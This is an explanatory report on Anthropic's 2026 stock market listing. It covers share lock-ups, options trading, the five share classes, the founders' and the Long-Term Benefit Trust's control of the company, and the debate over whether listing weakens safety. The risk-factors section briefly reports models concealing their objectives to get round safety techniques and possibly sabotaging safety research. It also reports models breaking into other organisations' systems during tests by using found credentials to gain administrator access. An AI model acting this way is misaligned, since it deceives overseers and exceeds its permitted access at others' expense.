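Each release could increase the free float by 27%. At $121.04, 303 million shares are worth $36.7 billion, six to eight times what Nasdaq-100 funds are likely to spend six days later. Eligible holders don't have to sell, but if they sold just one share in six, that would be enough to meet the funds' likely demand.

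The price need not fall on the day a lock-up ends, because everyone knows the date in advance. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka, who studied 1,948 lock-ups that ended between 1988 and 1997, found an average fall of about 1.5% over three days and a lasting 40% rise in trading volume. Shares in companies backed by venture capital fell further, because their early investors were keener to sell. Anthropic has many such investors, and somebody who bought in the Series H round in May may already have roughly doubled their money. Selling by these investors could also make the price steadier, because it takes more money to move the price when more shares are available to trade.

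Both releases together would bring the float to only about 13% of the outstanding shares, leaving more than 11 billion shares outside it. Lock-ups in American IPOs typically last 180 days, which would run to the middle of May 2027. The law also generally stops buyers in a private placement from reselling for six months, which for the seven technology companies means until 20 May. If Anthropic's remaining lock-ups follow the usual pattern, the share price will face a much more severe test in May than in December.

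### Options, research notes and the first results

Options on Anthropic's shares began trading in the week of 23 November. A call option gives its owner the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price before a certain date, and a put option gives the right to sell them. Inquisitr reported that traders had exchanged almost 500,000 contracts by noon on 24 November and were split between betting on a further fall and betting on a rebound. Those contracts covered nearly 50 million shares, or over 4% of the float.

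Hedging by options dealers can make price moves larger. Suppose a dealer sells a call on 100 shares with a strike price of $90 while the shares trade at $82. To limit its risk, the dealer buys 30 shares. When the price rises to $92, the buyer is much more likely to use the option, so the dealer now needs about 60 shares and buys 30 more, which can push the price higher. If the price drops back, the dealer sells those 30 shares. A dealer that has sold puts hedges by selling shares short, and has to sell more as the price falls.

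This might have added to both the slump on 24 November and the surge that followed. But it happens only when dealers have sold more options than they have bought, and there are no public figures on their positions in Anthropic. Puts also gave sceptics an easier way to bet against the shares than borrowing them. The price reached its low in the same week, which is consistent with Edward Miller's theory about scarce shares, but the quick recovery is hard to reconcile with it. Moadel (2026) noted in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* that a futures contract was coming too, which would give both sides another way to bet.

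Research from the lead banks should be more favourable. American rules bar an IPO's underwriters from publishing research on the company for at least 10 days, and most wait for 25. For Anthropic the 25 days end on Sunday 13 December, so Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley could publish from the following day. Daniel Bradley, Bradford Jordan and Jay Ritter found that when this period ended for IPOs from 1996 to 2000, analysts immediately began covering about three-quarters of the companies, almost always with a favourable rating, and those companies' shares beat the market by about 4% over five days. Anthropic's shares will probably gain less, because at least a dozen analysts had already recommended them by 1 December. At $121 the shares had also passed several of those analysts' price targets, including Wedbush's $120 and the $105 set by CLSA and New Street.

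Anthropic's first results as a listed company will cover the fourth quarter. It has until 31 March 2027 to file its annual report, although most large companies publish their results by February. The headline result may look dreadful, because revaluing Amazon's remaining notes will add a loss of about $78 billion if the shares end December at $121.04. That loss would come from the rise in the share price, but a reader who doesn't know about the notes could easily mistake it for a collapse in the business.

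### How SpaceX's first weeks compared

SpaceX sold its shares at about $135 in June, and they peaked at $201.80 two trading days after their first close. Anthropic's shares were only 6% above the offer price at the same stage, and reached their high so far, $124.17, on the eleventh day of trading. Both peaks were almost exactly 50% above the offer prices.

SpaceX's shares swung sharply in the following weeks, and some investors took this as a warning against buying Anthropic at once, according to Reuters. Rob Hackel, who runs the brokerage RF Lafferty, saw no need to "get on it on the first trade". He was right about Anthropic, since by 3 December an investor who had bought at the first trade was up 9%, while one who had waited until the close on 24 November was up 48%. But waiting two days after SpaceX's first close could have meant paying 25% more, so the two listings are a poor basis for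 a rule about when to buy.

### OpenAI and the offerings postponed to 2027

Reuters reported that many investors treat Anthropic's shares as a measure of AI stocks in general. Their price therefore probably affects what investors will pay for private competitors. Inquisitr noted on 24 November that a long slump could pull down the valuations of AI start-ups. At that day's close, Anthropic's fully diluted valuation was $1.47 trillion, not far above the $1.25 trillion at which OpenAI was trying to raise money. By 3 December, Anthropic's valuation was $2.18 trillion.

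OpenAI can argue that the rise in Anthropic's shares makes its own price a bargain. Its prospective investors can reply that Anthropic's shares rose partly because Anthropic has been growing faster, and that they can sell those shares whenever they like. OpenAI had already lowered the valuation it was seeking before the rally, and has not so far reversed the cut. The two companies' prices need not move together, since they compete for many of the same customers.

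If OpenAI lists in 2027, as it has indicated it may, it could benefit from the rules that brought SpaceX and Anthropic into the Nasdaq-100 within weeks, provided it chooses Nasdaq and is large enough. But it would be raising money after investors had put more than $200 billion into Anthropic and SpaceX, and possibly just as Anthropic's early backers were selling. There is no clear sign that investors have run out of money, since they later paid over $120 for Anthropic shares that had cost $83.

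Reuters reported on Anthropic's second day of trading that AI and infrastructure companies had moved their IPOs to 2027, so most of them had presumably decided before they could see how Anthropic's shares would do. The sell-off that began in October is a more likely reason for the delays. Anthropic's recovery may persuade some of them to go ahead early in the new year. But a company planning an ordinary IPO can't count on the same reception, because it would lack Anthropic's growth and, in most cases, early entry into the big indexes.

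## Who controls Anthropic now that it is listed?

Anthropic's seven co-founders share control of the company with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in it. One special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and another lets the trust elect most of the board. People who bought shares on Nasdaq own part of any future profits, but they can't outvote the founders even if they all vote together. If the founders and the trust came into conflict, the result would probably depend on a single board seat, and Anthropic's employees may have the final say over that seat.

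### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of share, while most listed companies have one, with one vote per share. Anthropic called its structure "novel" on the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It offered only Class A shares to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, early investors, staff | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
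| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the other three directors. If roughly 3.7 billion of the 13.37 billion outstanding shares are Class N, the 1.127 billion shares sold in the IPO carry about 6% of the general vote.

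Amazon and Google have less say than their stakes would suggest. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus, which put Amazon at 14.6% of the stock and Google at 13.4%. Amazon's figure is above its 12% cap, probably because SEC rules also count shares that a holder can obtain within 60 days, and more of Amazon's notes convert at the end of December. All of this stock is Class N. If Amazon sold some to an unaffiliated buyer, those shares would generally convert to Class A and gain a vote each, but the founders would still have 50.1% of the vote.

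The founders hold their share through a company called Founder LLC. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the company's members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom many accounts describe as an eighth co-founder, is not a member. Anthropic said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

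Public shareholders can still sell their shares, receive any dividends and sue over breaches of duty. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on charter changes that would harm the rights of that class in particular. But public shareholders cannot replace the management or change the company's strategy if the founders disagree.

### Electing a director

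If an investment fund nominated a candidate for one of the three seats that the general vote fills, and every Class A shareholder supported her, the founders' candidate would still win, with 501 of every 1,000 votes to her 499.

If a majority of the founders can't agree, their Class F votes are generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, Popular AI explained. A candidate with 60% of the Class A votes would then also get 60% of the founders' votes and win. So four founders acting together can fill all three seats, and public shareholders decide only when the founders are deadlocked.

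Rijo found in the exhibits to the prospectus that two charities that own Anthropic shares have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies, which let him cast their votes. The proxies add little to the founders' power when the founders agree. But if the proxies cover Class A shares, each of those votes would count about twice as much as usual in a deadlock, because the Class F share would copy it.

The LTBT elects the other four directors without a shareholder vote. As of October, it had filled three of these seats, with the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former Microsoft and General Motors finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth was empty. The other directors were the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The trust could therefore choose a majority of the board, but it had chosen only half of the directors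 then serving.

One of the trust's four seats is for a "designated" director. When the LTBT elects this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 吕. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. The trust can therefore count on only three of the seven seats, the same number as the founders.

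An empty board seat could also help the founders. Under the charter in force before the IPO, the chief executive broke any tie on the board (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). If the new charter kept that rule, Dario Amodei would decide a 3–3 vote.

### A takeover bid

Suppose a large technology company offers $200 a share for Anthropic, or about $2.7 trillion for all outstanding shares, and nearly every investor wants to accept.

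The usual way to buy a whole company is a merger. Under Delaware law, the target's board must first approve the agreement, and then shareholders with a majority of the outstanding votes must support it. The directors chosen by the LTBT could block the deal on the board if they voted together and the board was full, and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote because the other shareholders have only 49.9% of the votes.

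The bidder could instead offer to buy shares directly from investors, which is known as a hostile tender offer. Buying every Class A and Class N share would cost $2.7 trillion and give it all of Anthropic's profits, but only 49.9% of the general vote. It couldn't elect any directors unless the founders were divided, so no sensible buyer would pay that price.

A friendly deal would need much less support. Four directors and four founders would have enough votes to approve a sale even if every other shareholder objected, unless the charter sets a higher bar for mergers. Shareholders could still sue the directors for neglecting their duties. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would probably make such a case harder to win, because it lets directors turn down the highest bidder in favour of one they trust more with the technology.

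### Removing or overruling the trust

Shareholders were always meant to have a check on the trustees if a large enough supermajority of them agreed. Lawyers who had helped to design the trust explained this in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They called the trust "a kind of modest experiment" and said the required supermajority would grow as the trust gained experience and the company's technology became more powerful.

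Some governance scholars like this feature. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Jesse Fried, in a Harvard paper, considers Anthropic a better model than OpenAI, whose controlling foundation has no equivalent check. Investors could end the trust if the trustees did something plainly foolish, but the danger is that they might also end it for getting in the way of profits.

That comparison used the rules from before the IPO, and outside investors' power is less clear now. In early October, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let shareholders override the trust. Turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several share classes. Loops concluded that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was then private. Anthropic has since filed the agreement with its prospectus.

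How hard it is to remove the trust depends on the percentage required and which shares count towards it. If the Class F votes count, outside investors can never reach a supermajority without the founders. With the founders' support, reaching a threshold of 75%, for example, would take half of the Class A votes, and reaching 85% would take 70% of them. If only shares with a financial stake count, and Class N is among them, then Amazon and Google together could block anything that needed more than 72%.

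The founders and employees may also have an easier way around the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that together they can overrule it. Suppose the trustees decide that Anthropic is taking reckless risks and want to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive. They can't dismiss him themselves, but four directors could. The trust can freely replace three of its directors with people who share its view. If the designated director sides with the founders, the trustees need to replace that person too, and the nominating committee can send the question to the employees. If the employees support the designated director, Amodei keeps his job. Even if he lost it, he would stay on the board for as long as the founders voted for him.

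The employees are therefore a kind of referee between the founders and the trust. They know the company well, and many joined because of its mission. But they also work for the people whose future they would be deciding, and because they own stock, they have reason to dislike anything that might lower the share price. Rijo noted that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor, which keeps the vote with people who chose to stay.

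### What happens as the founders leave

The Class F share has no fixed end date, but it will disappear once most of the co-founders have gone. Anthropic's board will then split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Companies used to adopt staggered boards like this to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since dropped them.

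Class A shareholders would then decide the general vote but would still elect only three directors. If one of those seats came up each year, a discontented investor would have to win three annual elections in a row to fill them, and would still have a minority of the board. The LTBT would have the other four seats and no founders to oppose it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point.

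Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust. If the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This protection is much weaker than the trust, because the new holder could choose directors who interpreted those provisions very loosely.

### What directors of a public benefit corporation owe

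Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Anthropic's directors must also weigh its public purpose and the people it affects, but the law does not specify how much weight each should get. A director meets this duty if the decision is informed, free of personal conflicts of interest, and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. The directors would almost certainly meet it whether they delayed a powerful model because it might help terrorists or released it on time because they thought the safeguards were good enough. The law therefore gives them plenty of discretion, and *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) says in the rest of its title that the filing also gives the company "wiggle room".

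Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty. Delaware requires them to own at least 2% of a company's shares or, for a listed company, $2 million worth, whichever is less. At about $117 a share, $2 million buys roughly 17,100 Anthropic shares. Before the IPO, 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion, so the listing has made it far easier for ordinary investors to sue, and a group of individuals could now qualify by pooling their shares.

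The public can't sue under this rule, even though Anthropic's purpose is to benefit humanity. Someone harmed by one of its models would need a different legal claim. The LTBT probably can't sue under it either, because its single Class T share has no financial value. That leaves investors to enforce the mission in court, and many of them would rather the company made more money. They would also struggle to win, since judges defer to informed directors and Delaware's courts have hardly tested the duty.

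Delaware also requires PBCs to report to shareholders on their public benefit at least every two years, and Anthropic has promised to do so publicly every year. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with comments from the LTBT. The report shows outsiders how the company judges itself but gives them no power to act if they disagree.

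PBC status is also easier to give up than it used to be. Until 2020, Delaware required two-thirds of the votes to drop it. Delaware now requires a simple majority unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold. The board would have to propose the change, and the founders could then approve it alone. Public shareholders who wanted Anthropic to pursue only profit couldn't force the change.

### What "controlled company" status lets Anthropic skip

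Nasdaq calls a company "controlled" if one person or group has more than half of the voting power for electing directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects four of its seven directors, not because of the founders.

Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from its rules that most directors must be independent and that independent directors must set executives' pay and choose board candidates. Controlled companies still need an audit committee of independent directors to check the accounts.

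Anthropic is exempt from the independence rule because of the trust's power over the board. KSL reported that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee, which can refuse the trust's choice for the designated seat.

Anthropic may not need the other exemptions. In October, four of its six directors were neither founders nor employees, so its board probably had an independent majority.

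### Does the design protect the mission or the founders?

On its page about the LTBT, Anthropic argues that PBC status is not enough because the law allows directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them directly accountable for doing so. Normally, only shareholders can vote directors out. The trust is meant to correct this by giving people without a financial stake the power to choose most of the board.

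Anthropic justifies the founders' share by saying that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Reuters quoted the phrase from the September draft in a story that Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that the founders' combined economic stake is small, so without special votes they would have had little say after the IPO.

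Anthropic's directors are protected against shareholders. An activist investor who buys 5% of an ordinary company can threaten to replace its directors unless they cut costs or raise profits. At Anthropic, such an investor could complain or sell, but could not win a vote to replace the directors. When Dario Amodei said in November that Anthropic would delay its next large training run, no shareholder had the votes to stop him.

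Investors did not demand an obvious discount for giving up this power. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to humanity might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Investors still ordered far more shares than Anthropic was selling. They might have paid even more for shares with real votes, but there is no way to tell.

Groups that represent shareholders object to any company giving its founders a permanent majority of the votes. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large American pension funds, wants unequal voting rights to end within seven years of an IPO. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued against permanent dual-class stock in a 2017 paper because founders who can't lose a vote may stay in charge long after they have stopped being the best people for the job. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and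 Anete Pajuste later found that companies with unequal votes are worth more than similar companies when they list, but that the advantage fades within about six to nine years. If Anthropic follows that pattern, the founders' control should cost investors little at first and more in the 2030s.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compared Anthropic with The New York Times. Anthropic's founders are in some ways better protected than any of their counterparts. Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with ten votes each, so his power shrinks if he sells enough of them. The founders' 50.1% stays the same however many shares they own or Anthropic issues. Anthropic's public shareholders can't elect any directors while the founders agree, whereas those of The New York Times elect nearly a third of the board in their own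 right. But Anthropic's founders can choose fewer than half of its directors, while Zuckerberg can choose Meta's whole board.

Protecting the founders' control may not protect the mission. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the founders have enormous fortunes in its stock and could want higher profits as much as any fund manager. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, since people can also want more money for their favourite causes. The founders' control stops other shareholders from forcing Anthropic to abandon its mission. If the founders abandoned it, only the trust could object effectively, and the designated seat makes it harder for the trust to do so.

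### Is the trust strong enough to check them?

According to Popular AI, Anthropic's prospectus says the LTBT's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and can change the directors, who may then act differently, but they can't block the release of a model. When Anthropic created the trust, it also gave the trustees the right to advance notice of certain major board decisions, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. These powers are narrower than *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) suggested. Bilanz published that article, a German version of one from the Wall Street Journal, a few days before the prospectus came out. It called the trust opaque and said it could stop company decisions.

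Changing directors takes time, so the trust is better suited to correcting gradual drift than to stopping an imminent dangerous decision. That may be a reasonable division of work, because trustees who met occasionally would make poor day-to-day managers. But in an emergency, the public would depend on the directors already in place.

OpenAI's experience suggests that even an immediate legal power can fail. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressured the directors. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalled the episode in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* when asking who at Anthropic could say no. An attempt to remove Anthropic's founders could easily provoke a similar revolt. Its employees would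 have more to lose than OpenAI's did, because their stock now has a market price that would drop within minutes of the news.

Mowshowitz objects to who the trustees are, and considers the LTBT "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The others are Ben Bernanke, who used to run the US Federal Reserve, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One place is vacant. Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four has made a career of AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, had done so, but he left in 2024 to work for the US government.

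The trustees' main job is to choose good directors, and a former central banker like Bernanke may be better at that than a machine-learning researcher. He is also hard to intimidate and doesn't need the job. But the directors on the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, are business executives. The people who know most about AI safety are founders such as Olah, who studies how AI models work internally, and the trust is supposed to check them. If the founders told the trustees that a new model was safe, the trustees would have to rely on advisers to judge whether that was true.

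The existing trustees also appoint new ones by majority vote, Zinner reported, and must give the nominating committee advance notice. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Letting trustees choose new members keeps investors and founders from packing the trust with allies, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to correct a group that has become too friendly with management. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the IPO to put the whole structure under growing pressure. The trustees could quickly answer part of the criticism by appointing somebody who has spent a career on AI safety to their own vacant place or to the board seat that was still empty in October.

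## Does a stock market listing weaken Anthropic's commitment to safety?

Anthropic listed too recently for its conduct to show whether the listing has weakened its commitment to safety. Research on other industries has found that listed companies that only just meet profit forecasts tend to have more workplace injuries, which is some reason to worry. Critics object most to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally if safety measures fell behind, but it did that in February 2026, nine months before the listing. Competition with other AI developers explains that decision at least as well as pressure from shareholders. The listing has made Anthropic disclose more about its risks, and it could be sued if it misleads investors.

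### What Anthropic told investors could go wrong

A prospectus must list risk factors, meaning anything that could seriously hurt the investment. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that these took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. Many are routine, such as losing key staff. But Anthropic also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

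Some of the warnings are about Anthropic's own models. Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could therefore sabotage that work or plant flaws in later models. Anthropic added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that their alignment may become harder to measure.

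Anthropic also described real incidents in which four of its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook said in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that such failures are a real investment risk, which grows as AI agents get more autonomy and access to more systems.

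Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. This matters even more to the public than to investors, who can lose only what they paid for their shares. If an incident caused $5 trillion of damage, victims would be more than $3 trillion short even if they could somehow collect the full value of Anthropic's outstanding shares, which was about $1.56 trillion in early December. A company that cannot pay for the worst harm it might do has too little financial reason to prevent it, which the legal economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Anthropic had this problem before the listing, and selling shares did not solve it.

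Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. He wants AI companies to publish a second document for the public. Investor disclosure leaves this gap because the law requires Anthropic to describe a disaster only as far as it would affect the shares.

### Speeding up AI with AI

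Anthropic told investors that it intends to use its models to develop better models. Recursive self-improvement would go further, with AI systems designing and training their own successors without human help. Mowshowitz concluded that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. Anthropic also warned investors that its models could improve faster than it can develop and test safeguards for them.

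Amendments to the prospectus made this warning more specific. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it had previously failed to notice a large increase in the speed of its own research, and that it might soon cross a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. Anthropic crosses this threshold when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Eight days later, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what current models had done. The day before, it had concluded in a safety report that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold.

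The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the whole company. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic also said that it did not plan to let Claude design its most advanced models without effective human oversight, and it was considering changing the policy to guarantee this. The article cautioned that a prospectus is also a sales document, and that a company about to sell shares may like to be seen as close to a breakthrough.

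Anthropic warned investors that it doesn't always try to make as much money as it can, but Mowshowitz thought it had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. For example, customers who broke Anthropic's usage policies brought in $1.7 to $2.3 billion over nine months, and enforcing those policies would cost the company part of that money.

### Two disputes with the federal government

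In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic accepted harm to its business to uphold a principle. Its contracts banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous lethal weapons. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk and his department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

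Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's two supply chain risk designations in separate courts because they relied on different laws. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

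The direct loss is small. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, signed in July 2025, was worth $200 million, equal to 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The designation also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic warned that other customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models. The refusal is therefore evidence that Anthropic will turn down money, but the company has not yet had to give up a large part of its income.

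The second dispute is with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that a company has broken the law. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs its models.

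The two disputes give shareholders opposite incentives. Anthropic could probably have avoided the first by dropping some restrictions on its models, while the second gives it a reason to strengthen its safeguards.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), and the organisers counted more than 1,000 by 24 November.

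The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development to stop. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. The list shows that people with opposing views on AI distrust Anthropic. But the signers want very different things from the company, and most have no inside knowledge of it, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how a listing will change its behaviour.

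Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarised the organisers' three charges. The first is that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage. The prospectus largely supports this, though Anthropic also warned investors about the dangers. The second charge, that Anthropic weakened its promises to pause, is true. The third, that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, is harder to judge because its record is mixed. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes that softened a California bill, SB 1047, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it endorsed another California bill, SB 53, which became law.

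Some former allies are harsher. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. One was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September because he thought it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives.

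### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised that if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training until they were, regardless of what other companies did.

The February 2026 version removed this commitment. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) noted Anthropic's reasoning that some safeguards may be impossible unless the whole industry adopts them. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping while its competitors carried on. If rivals are only weeks behind, pausing alone may give the lead to a less careful company. One objection is that every developer can make this argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

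The listing is unlikely to have been the main cause, because Anthropic was still private in February. It also kept its restrictions on military use that month, although removing them would have pleased its largest potential government customer. But the Financial Times had reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was hiring lawyers for a possible IPO, so the company may already have been considering how investors would view a strict pause rule, though no public evidence shows that it was.

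In June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which many newspapers reported as a call for a worldwide pause. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* corrected them. Anthropic had written that it would be good for the world "to have the option" to slow or pause, which commits nobody to doing so. In October Mowshowitz likewise read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept independent evaluators working inside the company, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

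Anthropic then did slightly more than that. On 30 November, twenty days after the company told investors it had crossed the threshold, Dario Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks that did not depend on what competitors did. The delay is short and Anthropic chose its length, so it is a much weaker safeguard than the old rule. Still, it is the best evidence so far of how the listed company behaves, and it counts against the simplest form of the critics' argument. The shares rose the day Amodei announced the delay.

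### Anthropic's defence, and the argument for raising public money

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it proves that a careful company can succeed commercially and its competitors have to copy it. Other companies have sometimes followed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months of the first version of Anthropic's. On this view, Anthropic can influence how others build AI only if it has one of the best models, and building one requires far more computing than its founders could ever pay for. Public investors are one of the few sources of that much money.

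The weakness in this argument is that Anthropic can also influence others for the worse. If its 2023 promise encouraged them to make similar ones, its retreat in 2026 may encourage them to retreat too. Its success also gives competitors a reason to spend more and move faster. Anthropic needed the money to stay at the frontier until 2030, not immediately, so the case for the listing depends on whether the world is safer with Anthropic there. People who think it is will see the IPO as necessary, while its critics see it as funding the AI race.

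### Quarterly results

Listed companies report their results every few months, and their shares often drop if profits fall short of forecasts. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 finance executives for a 2005 paper, and about 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to reach a profit target. Safety research is easy to cut for this purpose because the savings are immediate, while the harm may not appear for years.

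Studies have also linked stock market pressure to physical safety. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in 2017 that injury rates were higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found in 2021 that workplace injuries fell substantially and stayed lower after private equity firms bought listed American companies and took them off the stock market. New owners change many things at once, so leaving the stock market may not be the only reason. Still, these studies make pressure over quarterly results the best-supported way a listing could weaken safety.

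It is less clear how far this applies to Anthropic. Its founders control the general vote, so shareholders cannot replace them for missing a forecast. Founder control also blocks "amoral drift", in which a bidder who cares only about profit can buy a more ethical company because each small shareholder takes the higher price and feels little responsibility for the result. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described this in a 2017 paper, and Hart also signed the statement against Anthropic.

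The founders still have to care about the share price, because Anthropic will probably have to raise more money to pay for its computing, and a low share price would make raising that money more expensive. Shareholders therefore have more influence through Anthropic's need for money than through their votes.

### What employees could lose

Anthropic has more than 5,000 staff, according to Nolan, so their $232.5 billion of equity averages around $45 million each. The earliest employees presumably own far more and recent ones far less. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee about $4.5 million. Someone with that much at stake may be slower to report a problem that could delay a model, even if nobody tells them to keep quiet.

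A listing could plausibly weaken Anthropic's commitment to safety, but there is little evidence that it has. Staff already had valuable stock before the listing, yet 533 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by AI companies' employees about controlling the speed of development, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026). They were almost half of all signers and roughly a tenth of Anthropic's staff. They risked little by signing, however, and could lose a great deal by supporting a real pause.

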